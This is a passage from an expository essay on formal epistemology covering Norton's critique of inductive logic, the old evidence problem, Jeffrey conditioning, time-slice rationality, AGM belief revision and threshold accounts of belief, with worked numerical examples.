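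Norton assumes that in a satisfactory calculus, splitting the possibilities further eventually makes no difference, just as the chance of rolling a six doesn't depend on which side of the table the die lands on. He then proves, given a continuity condition, that the only calculi that meet all these requirements are those in which every strength of support approaches the same value. In such a calculus, evidence supports a proposition no better than it supports a contradiction.

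We can avoid this result by choosing a preferred way to divide up the possibilities, or by giving higher priors to simpler hypotheses, as the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff did with a measure based on the length of computer programs. Norton responds that we need inductive reasons for these choices, which he says lie outside the probability calculus. Subjectivists avoid the symmetry by letting people choose their priors freely, but their posteriors reflect opinion as well as evidence.

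The proof is a strong argument against the hope that logic alone could determine degrees of support. It is a weaker objection to Howson, who never claimed completeness, or to anyone who thinks of probability as a way of organising what we already know. Deductive logic can't supply all its own premises either, but it is still the best theory of deduction.

### Local facts

Norton's own view, the material theory of induction, is that facts about a particular subject justify inductions, and universal rules do not. We can infer that all bismuth melts at 271 °C from a few samples that do, but we can't infer that all wax melts at 91 °C from a few samples that do. The two arguments have the same form, but bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many mixtures.

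This theory explains why it was so hard to choose between Ann, Ben and Cara without knowing anything about birds. It also deals easily with "grue", because what we know about the chemistry of emeralds gives us no reason to expect a change in 2100. The obvious worry is that we learned by induction that elements are uniform, and that this induction must have relied on further facts, which we also learned by induction, and so on. Norton replies that the facts of science support one another, like the stones of an arch, and that no single rule has to support them all. Someone with Hume's doubts will still ask what justifies those facts as a whole.

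Bayesians can represent much of this in a prior. Suppose you have a credence of 0.01 that samples of the same element always melt at the same temperature. If they don't, you expect any two samples to match half the time. You test two samples of each of ten elements, and every pair matches. This multiplies the odds on uniformity by 2^10 and raises your credence in it from 0.01 to 0.91. If one sample of bismuth then melts at 271 °C, your credence that the next will do so is about 0.96. Without similar evidence about waxes, your credence that a second sample of a wax will melt at the same temperature as the first would be about 0.5. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, describes psychological models by Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum that learn in this way, so that the prior for one task reflects the evidence from earlier ones. You still need a starting credence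 in uniformity, and if it were zero, it would stay at zero after the ten elements.

Williamson's solution is to keep probabilistic credences and give up conditionalisation. He argues that conditionalisation conflicts with matching credences to known frequencies. Suppose you know that 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough, and that 97 per cent of those with tuberculosis do. It seems natural to have a credence of 0.17 that Cheesewright will cough if you know only that he is 21, 0.97 if you learn that he has tuberculosis, and 0.17 if you learn that he doesn't. But if these are all conditional credences from one prior, the first must be a weighted average of the other two, so it can be 0.17 only if you are already certain that he doesn't have tuberculosis.

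The natural reply is that the third number should be lower, since 17 per cent is an average that includes people with tuberculosis. Williamson objects that Cheesewright will always lack some feature that makes coughs more likely, and that once anyone told you so, you would no longer be entitled to 0.17. A Bayesian can answer that Cheesewright presumably also has features that make a cough more likely, so this news needn't change the probability much. But the two norms don't determine how much it should change.

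On Williamson's theory, you choose new credences for each body of evidence. They must fit what you know about frequencies and otherwise be as close to even as possible. Before you see any ravens, your credence that the next is black is 1/2, as Ann's is. After 100 black ravens, you infer that at least 97 per cent of ravens are black, because a run like that would have a probability below 5 per cent if fewer were. Your credence must then be between 0.97 and 1, so you choose 0.97. The 5 per cent threshold can vary with how bad a mistake would be. Peden (2017), in *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, defends a related theory by the American philosopher Henry Kyburg, who also based probabilities on known frequencies and rejected conditionalisation. Peden uses this theory to answer both Goodman and Norton.

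These theories allow even Ann to learn from experience, but they can leave her open to a Dutch strategy. Her prior credence that the next raven would be black, given that the first 100 were, was 1/2, so she is exposed if she plans to move to 0.97 after seeing 100 black ravens. Williamson can reply that people needn't have credences in advance about everything that might become evidence, and that they can't violate credences they don't have.

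The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that priors still matter. Suppose a coin lands heads 30 times in 100 tosses, and the method puts its chance of heads between 22 and 38 per cent. Williamson's rule would make your credence in heads 0.38, but if you had good reason to think the coin was fair, you might put the result down to luck. Williamson accepts that such reasons can override the estimate, and leaves open what you should then infer. Conditionalisation does give an answer, but only if you supply a prior. If you started with a credence of 0.99 that the coin was fair, and otherwise thought every bias equally probable, your credence that it is fair should now be 0.19.

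## What kinds of learning does conditionalisation fit badly?

Conditionalisation can work only if a person already has credences in the hypothesis and the evidence, is not yet certain of the evidence, then becomes certain of it and stays certain. Learning often fails to meet these conditions. Some of the exceptions only limit where the rule applies, but in at least one case the rule gives the wrong answer.

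### Evidence that was already known

Mercury's perihelion, the point on its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier calculated this discrepancy in the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and many physicists found this a powerful argument for the theory. Glymour (1980) conjectures in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* that without this argument the British would not have sent the eclipse expedition of 1919.

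Glymour objects that Bayesians can't explain why the argument was any good. General relativity entails the discrepancy, so c(E|H) is 1. But astronomers had long been certain of the discrepancy, so c(E) was 1 too, and Bayes' theorem gives

c(H|E) = 1 × c(H) / 1 = c(H).

If evidence confirms a hypothesis only by raising its probability, the known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit doesn't confirm general relativity, because conditionalising on something you're already certain of changes nothing. Allowing for slight doubt about the observation makes little difference. If your credence in the discrepancy is 0.999 and your credence in the theory is 0.1, conditionalising on the discrepancy raises your credence in the theory to at most about 0.1001.

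Glymour's objection is about what counts as confirming evidence, while John Earman's version of the problem is about updating. Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he worked out that it entailed the discrepancy, and he was right to. But he had made no new observation, and with nothing new to conditionalise on, conditionalisation would have left his credences unchanged. So he seems to have broken the rule.

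In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber replies that Einstein did learn something, namely that his theory entails the discrepancy. Probabilism normally leaves no room for such discoveries, because it requires certainty about every logical truth from the start. Garber relaxes this requirement by treating "H entails E" as a separate proposition that a person can be unsure of. The person must only give no credence to H and "H entails E" both being true while E is false. In his example, you are certain of E throughout and have these credences:

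| | H entails E | H doesn't entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose your credence in H is 0.4, your credence that H entails E is also 0.4, and your credence that both are true is 0.3. If you then work out that H entails E, conditionalising rules out the possibilities in which it doesn't, and your credence in H rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Garber proves that credences like these are possible, but not that anyone should have them. If the two numbers in the first row were 0.1 and 0.3, and both numbers in the second row were 0.3, your credence in H would still start at 0.4, but the same discovery would lower it to 0.25. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson gave conditions under which your credence in H must rise. Their conditions concern whether a theory and its rival explain the evidence, which is a looser relation than entailing it. One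 condition is that you are more confident in the theory if it alone explains the evidence than if only its rival does. Another is that you are at least as confident in the theory if both explain the evidence as if neither does.

*Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that solutions of this type are either unsound or under-motivated. Their conditions come close to assuming the result, since each ranks a case where the theory explains the evidence above one where it doesn't. But the conditions are plausible for a physicist in 1915, and Earman's version is meant only to show that Einstein's change of mind can fit conditionalisation. It can if we no longer require certainty about all logical truths. This is a real drawback, because van Fraassen has argued that, on some weak assumptions, doubt about what a theory entails conflicts with probabilism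 itself. On Earman's version, then, the usual theory applies only to people who see at once everything that a hypothesis entails.

This reply doesn't answer Glymour's own objection. Physicists today are certain that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit exists and that general relativity entails it, so neither fact can raise their credence in the theory, but they still regard the orbit as good evidence for it. Garber suggests asking what would happen if they hadn't known about the orbit. If their credence in the discrepancy were then below 1, learning of it would raise their credence in general relativity, as any successful prediction does.

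It is harder to say by how much, since that depends on what their credence in the discrepancy would have been. When we use the results of three coin tosses as evidence, we can go back to our credences from before the tosses. But Glymour points out that astronomers accepted the discrepancy gradually. Le Verrier's calculation and Simon Newcomb's, from about 1890, both relied on an approximation that might have been the source of the whole discrepancy, and Eric Doolittle ruled this out only in 1912. No single earlier credence is the right one to use. We also can't easily calculate one by averaging over the rival theories, because the average has to include theories nobody has thought of.

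Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects Garber's approach altogether and says that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, find that philosophers regard no solution as definitive. They propose that known evidence confirms a hypothesis when we become more confident that only that hypothesis can account for it. Whichever proposal is best, Glymour's version of the old evidence problem is a problem for a definition of confirmation, not for the rule for changing credences. Someone can conditionalise on everything they learn without defining evidence by its effect on their present credences.

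### Theories nobody had thought of

Garber's reply assumes that Einstein already had a credence in general relativity when he worked out what it entails. Earman describes a physics student who has no such credence. The first thing she hears about general relativity is that it entails the old data about Mercury. She forms a credence in the new theory and lowers her credence in Newton's. She can't have done this by conditionalising, because she never had a credence below 1 in the entailment.

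If conditionalisation is only a norm for plans, the student hasn't broken it, since she had no plan for hearing about a theory she didn't know existed. But then we still haven't explained why she should become less confident in Newton's theory.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, base their account on a second rule, that when you think of a new theory, you should preserve the ratios between your credences in the old ones. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that the test strips are perfect, and that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. She then thinks of a third possibility, that the strips are contaminated and would give a positive result for any dish.

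Five positive results have a probability of 10^−10 if the kitchen is careful and 0.00032 if it is careless. If the inspector began with equal credences in these two hypotheses, the odds are 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. When she adds the third hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated, she must keep those odds. She gives the new hypothesis a prior, as if she had thought of it before the tests, and then updates on the results. If the prior is 1/3, her credence in contamination becomes 0.9997, and her credence that the kitchen is careless falls from almost 1 to about 0.0003. Even a prior of 1/100 would give her a credence of 0.98 in contamination. The old evidence thus confirms the new theory, and the physics student can lower her credence in Newton's theory for the same reason.

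If the inspector was certain that the kitchen was either careful or careless, her credences in those two hypotheses already added up to 1, which left nothing for a third. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore add a "catch-all" hypothesis, that the truth is something she hasn't thought of. Earman had considered taking each new theory's probability from a catch-all's, but he worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller probabilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a numerical probability. In one version of their proposal, all the inspector's credences are conditional on the truth lying among the hypotheses she has considered.

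This means she has no unconditional credence that the kitchen is careless, only a credence conditional on one of her hypotheses being true. Earman thought we need unconditional credences to make decisions. But Savage and the economist John Harsanyi held that we often decide using credences conditional on some simplifying assumption.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that people who follow the rule also lose the usual guarantee that their opinions will merge with the true hypothesis in the long run. For example, suppose you toss a fair coin 20 times, and someone then suggests that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence you saw. The results are about a million times as probable on this hypothesis as on the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so even a prior of 1/100 gives you a credence of 0.9999 in it. The next toss may refute it, but someone can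 always propose another that fits every toss so far.

Conditionalisation divides credence among a fixed list of hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis to the list is a different kind of change, so it limits the rule's scope but doesn't refute it. Garber noted that if you construct a theory specifically to account for some evidence, that evidence shouldn't raise your credence in the theory, because you already used the evidence to choose your initial credence. The 2021 paper offers a forward-looking version of the rule that keeps a form of the guarantee. You could also give a hypothesis like the one about the coin a tiny prior, since before the tosses you would have had no reason to favour it over a million others.

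### Evidence short of certainty

Conditionalisation requires you to become certain of your evidence, but many experiences only make something more probable. Jeffrey imagined a gambler considering a racehorse called Mudrunner, which runs very well on muddy courses. She looks at the dark clouds and becomes more confident, but not certain, that the course will be muddy.

Suppose that her credence that Mudrunner will win is 0.8 if the course is muddy and 0.2 if it is dry, and that the clouds raise her credence in mud from 0.3 to 0.7. Jeffrey's rule keeps the two conditional credences fixed and reweights them:

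- Before: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38
- After: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

In general, if an experience directly changes your credences in the members of a partition E1, E2 and so on, then

new c(H) = new c(E1) × old c(H|E1) + new c(E2) × old c(H|E2) + …

If one member's new credence is 1, the others drop out and this is ordinary conditionalisation.

The gambler may not be able to conditionalise on a description of the clouds instead, because people often can't describe what they have noticed. Konek, in *The Art of Learning*, describes a pathologist who looks at stained cells and becomes 80 per cent confident that they show a particular cancer. Her training makes this reasonable, but she may have no idea which features of the cells she is responding to. Recognising a friend's voice is similar. In such cases the person has not become certain of any proposition.

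Jeffrey's rule follows from the laws of probability if the conditional credences stay the same. Under this condition, called rigidity, the clouds affect the gambler's opinions about the race only through her opinion about the mud. In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg argued that the condition fails in ordinary cases.

Suppose you are about to look at a jelly bean. Your credence that it is red is 0.25, and your credence that the lighting is tricky, so that any bean would look red, is 0.1. You treat these as independent. When you look, the bean seems red, and your credence that it is red rises to 0.77. If you then learned that the lighting was tricky, your credence that the bean is red should return to 0.25. The table compares two ways of responding to the bean's seeming red.

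| Possibility | Before | Jeffrey's rule, applied to "red" | Conditionalising on "it looks red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, tricky light | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Red, normal light | 0.225 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Not red, tricky light | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.231 |
| Not red, normal light | 0.675 | 0.208 | 0 |

Both columns give a credence of 0.77 that the bean is red. But under Jeffrey's rule, your credence that it is red given tricky lighting is 0.077/0.100, which is also 0.77, so learning about the lighting would make no difference. If you conditionalise on how the bean looks, that credence is 0.077/0.308, or 0.25, as it should be. Jeffrey's rule always preserves judgements of irrelevance, so if the lighting was irrelevant to the bean's colour before you looked, it is still irrelevant afterwards.

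Weisberg's example illustrates confirmational holism, the wider view that the effect of an experience on your beliefs depends on your background beliefs, including beliefs about whether your senses are working properly. In Konek's example, your left arm tingles and you fear a heart attack, but then someone points out that you have been leaning on your elbow for an hour. An hour earlier, this information would not have affected your beliefs about your heart, but now it is a great relief.

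Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong partition. Looking changes your opinion about the lighting as well as the colour, so rigidity fails for "red" and "not red". The problem disappears if you enter new credences for all four possibilities in the table. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that the example is a problem for Jeffrey's rule.

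Wagner's defence is correct, but it means the rule contributes little, since in the jelly bean case you would have to work out the last column yourself before you could enter it. David Christensen had already complained that Jeffrey's rule takes the first effects of experience as given and doesn't explain how they depend on what you already believe. Jeffrey accepted this, and thought that people learn how to respond sensibly to experience in places like the laboratory, not from a theory of rationality.

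Gallow and Konek have proposed rules for some of the learning that conditionalisation fits badly. Gallow's rule covers evidence whose meaning depends on which background theory is true, and it reduces to conditionalisation when the evidence doesn't depend on theory. Konek's rule uses estimates of conditional chances, which are your best guesses at the chance of one proposition supposing another is true. He shows that it amounts to a restricted form of what Jeffrey called superconditioning, in which you change your credences as if you had conditionalised on some proposition in a larger set of possibilities, whether or not you could state that proposition. Anyone who updates differently has an alternative with higher expected accuracy according to every possible chance function. However, Konek's rule needs richer inputs than Jeffrey's.

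Conditionalisation remains correct whenever someone becomes certain of E and nothing more, so uncertain evidence doesn't refute it. The jelly bean example is a stronger objection to Jeffrey's rule, because it shows that the rule is reliable only for someone who already knows which of their opinions the experience bears on.

### Memories you can't trust

If your credence in a proposition is 1, conditionalising will never lower it. William Talbott pointed out in 1991 that this makes no allowance for forgetting. Someone who is certain that he is eating spaghetti one evening in March 1989 will probably have no idea a year later what he ate that evening. A defender of the rule can reply that this is a failure of memory rather than of reasoning.

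Frank Arntzenius's 2003 example is harder to answer, because the traveller in it doesn't actually forget anything. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to choose her path there. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and when she arrives the guardians replace her memory of the sea with one of the mountains. She knows all this. The coin lands heads, and on the way through the mountains she is certain of where she is. But once she arrives, her credence that she came by the mountains should be only 1/2, since she would seem to remember them in either case.

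A bookie can use a Dutch strategy against her. If she goes by the mountains, the bookie can sell her, for $1, a ticket that pays $1 if she went that way, then buy it back in Shangri-La for 50 cents. If she goes by the sea, the bookie can get the same ticket from her for nothing and sell it back to her in Shangri-La for 50 cents. She loses 50 cents either way. But the bookie must remember which path she took to know whether to buy or sell in Shangri-La, and she can't trust her own memory of it. Her loss doesn't show that she is irrational, because the bookie knows more than she does.

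This case refutes conditionalisation as a rule for every change of credence. The traveller has all the credences needed to apply the rule, but if she follows it she stays certain when she shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair by Michael Titelbaum. If two possibilities are each consistent with everything you were certain of at an earlier time and everything you are certain of now, the ratio of your credences in them should be the same at both times. In Shangri-La the traveller has lost the certainty she gained from the coin, so she has only the certainties she set out with, and her credence should return to 1/2. But Titelbaum's rule doesn't cover when to give up a certainty. The AGM theory of outright belief is an attempt to answer that question.

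A more radical response is Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, the view that what you should believe now depends only on your present state of mind, not on your earlier credences. On this view, the traveller's credence in each path should be 1/2 when she arrives, because her evidence then is neutral between them. People who respond properly to their evidence may usually seem to conditionalise, but that is a by-product of getting their credences right at each moment.

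This view fits badly with the subjective Bayesian's freedom to choose a prior, because together they would let you hold Ben's opinion about the next raven on Monday and Cara's on Tuesday without learning anything in between. To rule this out, a time-slice theorist needs something like Keynes's logical view.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that rationality does make demands on how beliefs change. Suppose someone puts two apples in an empty box and then takes one out while you watch. You should think that one is left, but only if you remember that there were two. Hedden's defenders can say that if you have forgotten the two apples, believing that five are left is no failure of rationality. Schwarz replies that an ideally rational person wouldn't forget, just as they would already know the answer to every solvable mathematical problem, although it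 may be sensible for people with limited memories to discard some information. Another worry is that you may not be able to look up your old credences. Schwarz answers that you don't need to, because conditionalisation governs how one state of mind should develop into the next.

Schwarz's main argument uses stranger cases. Suppose you build a machine that copies your kitchen, with you in it. Afterwards you and the copy have the same experiences and the same apparent memories. If only present evidence matters, and yours is neutral between being the original and being the copy, you should become undecided about whether you ever went to school, since the copy never did. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the original, because nothing has happened that you didn't expect.

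If you do become undecided, your belief becomes less accurate, as you could have foreseen. On Monday you would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you went to school, and on Saturday you would sell it for 60 cents, although the buyer knows nothing that you don't. You could even use the machine to deceive yourself. If you feared that a lump in your neck was cancer, you could make 100 copies of yourself with harmless lumps, and then be about 99 per cent confident that yours was harmless.

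A time-slice theorist could reply that your memories of school count as evidence because they are genuine, unlike the copy's. Schwarz tests this reply with three chests, one red, one green and one blue, one of which contains a treasure. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, that night someone replaces your memory with one of an empty chest. So on Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is. If only genuine memories count as evidence, your credence in "blue" should be 1 if the treasure is in the blue chest, because both memories are genuine. It should be 1/2 if the treasure is in the red or the green chest, because only one is. Your credence started at 1/3, so it is bound to rise, even if the treasure isn't in the blue chest. Counting apparent memories as evidence would keep it at 1/3, but counting them is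 also what made you, in the kitchen, doubt your schooldays.

The kitchen example is less secure than the chests example because it assumes that the copy isn't also a continuation of you, which Schwarz admits isn't obvious. If both are continuations of you, doubting which one you are looks more reasonable. But each version of the time-slice view has trouble with one of the two cases, which is a good reason to keep some norm connecting earlier and later beliefs.

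That norm can't be simple conditionalisation. For the three chests, Schwarz himself recommends a credence of 1/3 in each colour on Wednesday, whatever you saw on Monday and Tuesday. Since you know that your Wednesday beliefs can't depend on what you see on those days, you should update as if you were learning nothing. The same reasoning gives the traveller a credence of 1/2 when she reaches Shangri-La, because her beliefs there don't depend on which path she took.

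## Would a theory of outright belief handle belief change better?

The traveller in Shangri-La had to give up a certainty, which conditionalisation never allows. The rule also gives no guidance to someone who learns a proposition to which they had given zero credence. AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, deals with both kinds of change. It replaces credences with outright beliefs, which a person either has or lacks, and specifies how those beliefs should change when the person accepts a new one or gives one up.

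### Expansion, contraction and revision

In AGM theory, a person's opinions form a belief set, which is closed under logic: any sentence that follows from sentences in the set is also in it. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the American philosopher Isaac Levi read the set as what a person is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on belief sets:

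- Expansion adds a sentence, with everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a sentence, and as much else as necessary to stop the remaining beliefs from implying it.
- Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever it must to keep the beliefs consistent.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts an example in which you believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, so you also believe that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then you learn that it is in Brazil. If you just added this to your beliefs, they would contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The Levi identity defines revision by E as contraction by not-E (withdrawing it) followed by expansion by E (adding it). So you first withdraw "Massaguassú is not in Brazil", which means giving up at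 least one of your three original beliefs, and then add that it is in Brazil.

AGM theory has six basic postulates for revising your beliefs on learning E:

- Closure: your new beliefs are closed under logic.
- Success: you believe E.
- Inclusion: you believe nothing that doesn't follow from your old beliefs together with E.
- Preservation: if E is compatible with your old beliefs, you keep them all.
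- Consistency: your new beliefs are consistent, unless E itself is a contradiction.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent pieces of evidence have the same effect.

Logic doesn't determine which belief about John and Pedro to give up. AGM theory settles this with an ordering of your beliefs, which Gärdenfors called entrenchment. You give up the least entrenched beliefs first, so you will generally keep a law of nature over a report of a single fact. In 1988 Adam Grove described the same process using possible worlds. The worlds where all your beliefs are true are at the centre, and the others are arranged around them by how far they depart from your beliefs. When you learn E, you should believe whatever is true in all the closest worlds where E is true.

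A Bayesian can often handle this kind of belief change by keeping credences below 1. Suppose your credence is 0.98 in a claim about John's birthplace, 0.95 in one about Pedro's, and 0.9 in the claim that they are compatriots, and you treat the three claims as independent. If you learn that they can't all be true, conditionalising lowers these credences to 0.88, 0.69 and 0.38. Your initial credences determine which claim loses the most credence, whereas AGM theory needs an ordering of the claims as a further input.

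AGM theory has a clearer advantage when you need to give up a certainty, or to withdraw a belief without learning anything that contradicts it. The traveller can remove "I came by the mountains" from her belief set and keep whatever doesn't depend on it. But the theory takes the sentence to withdraw as given, so it doesn't explain why she should give up this certainty on reaching Shangri-La.

Even the theory's account of withdrawing a belief is disputed. Under a postulate called Recovery, if you withdraw a sentence and then add it back, you regain all your old beliefs. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had a child. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have one. Recovery requires you to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. This is because your original beliefs implied "if she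 had a child, she had a son and a daughter", and you keep that belief when you stop believing that she had a child. We can avoid the problem by recording only the beliefs a person holds independently, and discarding any consequence that loses its support. For belief sets that include all their logical consequences, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the search for a plausible account of withdrawal without Recovery an open issue.

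### The lottery paradox

Most of us seem to have both credences and outright beliefs, so we need an account of how the two are related. The simplest account is that believing something means having a credence of 1 in it. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that, on this account, anyone who conditionalises on evidence to which they gave positive credence also satisfies the AGM postulates.

Genin, in *Full & Partial Belief*, sets out three objections by Roorda to equating full belief with a credence of 1. First, you may fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States and still be more confident that he either was or wasn't a president. Second, a credence of 1 would commit you to accepting a bet that pays $1 if he was the 13th and costs you $1 million if he wasn't. Third, conditionalising would never let you give up a belief that had a credence of 1.

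The usual alternative is to say that you believe a proposition when your credence in it reaches a threshold, say 0.8. In 1961 Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox, which shows that thresholds conflict with closure under logic. Suppose a fair lottery has ten tickets, one of which will win. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.9, so you believe that it will, and you believe the same about each of the other nine. If your beliefs are closed under logic, you must believe that no ticket will win, but you know that one will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction at any threshold below 1.

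Kyburg concluded that beliefs need not be closed under logic, and the accuracy approach gives him some support. Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −4, and having no belief scores 0. Believing a proposition then has a positive expected score exactly when your credence in it is above 0.8. If you believe of each of the ten tickets that it will lose, you will have nine true beliefs and one false one, and score 5 whichever ticket wins. Someone who suspends judgement about all of them scores 0, so you are certain to do better, although you know your beliefs can't all be true. The drawback is that you can't freely combine your beliefs in an argument, and serving as premises is a large part of what beliefs are for.

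Others keep closure and try to exempt lotteries, for example by forbidding belief in any member of a set of propositions that are each probable but can't all be true. Korb showed in 1992 that such rules forbid far too much. Take any proposition you are confident but not certain of, such as "my car is where I parked it." For each ticket in a large lottery, "either my car has moved or this ticket will lose" is also very probable. Together, these propositions imply that every ticket will lose. But one ticket must win, so the rule forbids you to believe that your car is where you parked it.

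Lara Buchak doubts that any rule based only on credences can settle what to believe outright. Suppose a bus hit your parked car. In one case, you know only that the blue company runs 90 per cent of the buses in the area. In another, the blue and red companies run equal numbers of buses, but a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says that the bus was blue. Your credence that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both cases, but Buchak thinks you can rationally believe this outright only in the second.

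### Evidence that weakens a belief without contradicting it

Credences and outright beliefs can also conflict in how they change, even when the beliefs are consistent and closed under logic. Suppose you are walking to the library. Let A be the proposition that it is open, and E the proposition that its lights are off. The lights are always off when it is closed.

| Possibility | Your credence | After learning that the lights are off |
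|---|---|---|
| Open, lights on | 0.60 | 0 |
| Open, lights off | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Closed, lights off | 0.15 | 0.375 |

If the threshold for belief is 0.8, you believe that the library is open, because your credence is 0.85. You have no belief about the lights. Then you see that they are off. This is compatible with everything you believe, so by Preservation you should keep believing that the library is open. But conditionalising lowers your credence to 0.625, below the threshold, so you should stop believing it.

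Genin gives a similar case that makes Preservation look worse. Your credence is 0.6 that Alice owns a certain Ford, 0.3 that Bob does, and 0.1 that nobody in the office does, so you believe that it belongs to Alice or Bob. If you learn that it isn't Alice's, you lose most of your reason for that belief. Preservation still requires you to keep it, and therefore to conclude that the Ford is Bob's. Conditionalising raises your credence that it is Bob's to 0.75.

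*Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson, 2018) compares AGM theory with conditionalisation combined with a probability threshold for belief. If your beliefs are consistent and closed under logic both before and after the change, the two approaches can disagree only over Preservation, and when they do, AGM theory always leaves you with more beliefs. This disagreement never arises if the threshold is at or below the inverse of the golden ratio, about 0.618.

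To see why, let t be the threshold, and suppose that E is compatible with your beliefs but learning it would make you drop your belief in X. If you already believed E, closure would require a credence of at least t in "X and E", and learning E would leave your credence in X at t or higher. So you don't already believe E, and c(E) is below t. Since c(X|E) is also below t, your credence in "X and E" is below t². If t is 0.618 or less, t² is at most 1 − t, so your credence that X and E are not both true is above t, and you believe it. Since you also believe X, closure requires you to believe not-E, which contradicts the assumption that E is compatible with your beliefs.

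A threshold of 0.618 is low for a belief you intend to rely on. Under the scores above, it means counting a false belief as only about 1.6 times as bad as a true one is good. Shear and Fitelson therefore describe AGM theory as the more risk-seeking of the two approaches.

Inclusion raises a different worry about AGM theory as an account of induction. Suppose that seeing 100 black ravens is compatible with your beliefs. You may then conclude that the next one is black only if that follows from your old beliefs and the evidence. So you must already have believed that if the first 100 are black, the next one will be too. AGM theory doesn't explain where such a belief comes from. Bayesians have a similar problem with priors, but they can calculate how much each raven should change your confidence.

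### Keeping beliefs and credences in step

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, ask whether outright beliefs can change in step with credences. You might, for example, rely on outright beliefs during the day, when you have no time for arithmetic, and update your credences overnight. Your way of revising beliefs *tracks* conditionalisation if revising them directly always gives the same result as conditionalising and then deriving beliefs from your new credences. Lin and Kelly proved that no way of revising beliefs that satisfies both Inclusion and Preservation can track conditionalisation if the rule for deriving beliefs from credences is sensible. A sensible rule keeps beliefs consistent and closed under logic, sometimes suspends judgement, allows you to believe any answer given suitable credences, and never makes you drop an answer because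 it has become more probable.

Lin and Kelly give up Preservation. On their rule, you list the possible answers to a question and reject any answer if another is more than, say, three times as probable. In the library example, "open, lights on" is four times as probable as "closed, lights off", so you reject the latter and believe that the library is open. No other pair of answers differs by a factor of more than three. When you learn that the lights are off, you rule out "open, lights on", so you no longer have a reason to reject "closed, lights off". You therefore stop believing that the library is open, and you can work this out without using the probabilities again. Conditionalising gives the same result, since the two remaining answers then have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, which differ by a factor of less than three.

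However, the rule can make you believe something improbable. Suppose your credence that one suspect is guilty is 0.1, and 0.01 for each of 90 others. The first suspect is ten times as likely to be guilty as any other, so you believe that the first suspect did it, although you are 90 per cent confident that someone else did. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) proposes a rule that avoids this. You start with the most probable answer and add the next most probable, including any ties, until their total probability reaches a threshold. You then believe that one of these answers is true. With a threshold of 0.8, you would suspend judgement about the suspects, believe that the library is open, and drop that belief when you see that the lights are off.

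Hannes Leitgeb keeps the AGM postulates but is stricter about what counts as a belief. He requires beliefs to be stable, meaning that no evidence compatible with them would lower your credence in them to some threshold or below. In the library example, no such evidence can push your credence in A below 0.625. If the threshold is 0.61, you may believe that the library is open and keep believing it when you see that the lights are off. If the threshold is 0.8, you should never have believed it. Preservation holds in both cases. Leitgeb also proved that anyone who satisfies the AGM postulates and always requires a credence above the threshold for belief must have stable beliefs.

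Stability can be very demanding. Kelly and Lin imagine a doctor whose credence that a patient, Job, will live exactly n months is 1/2^n. She is more than 99.9 per cent confident that he will die within a year, but under stability she can't believe this or any other limit on how long he will live. For any month, she thinks Job is as likely to die in it as to live beyond it, so learning that he had reached that month would lower her credence that he will die by the end of it to 1/2. Yet if she moved a tiny amount of credence from the third month to the first, she could believe that he will die within two months. The rule in *Belief Revision from Probability* is less fragile. Under it, with a threshold of 0.99, the doctor believes that Job will die within seven months.

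Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, worked out exactly when beliefs based on a threshold are closed under logic, assuming that every possibility has a positive credence. Each possibility left open by the least probable proposition you believe must be more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together. The library example passes this test, since 0.25 is more than 0.15. If that proposition leaves ten possibilities open, your credence in it must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. So the more finely you divide up the possibilities, the harder it is to have informative beliefs that are closed under logic.

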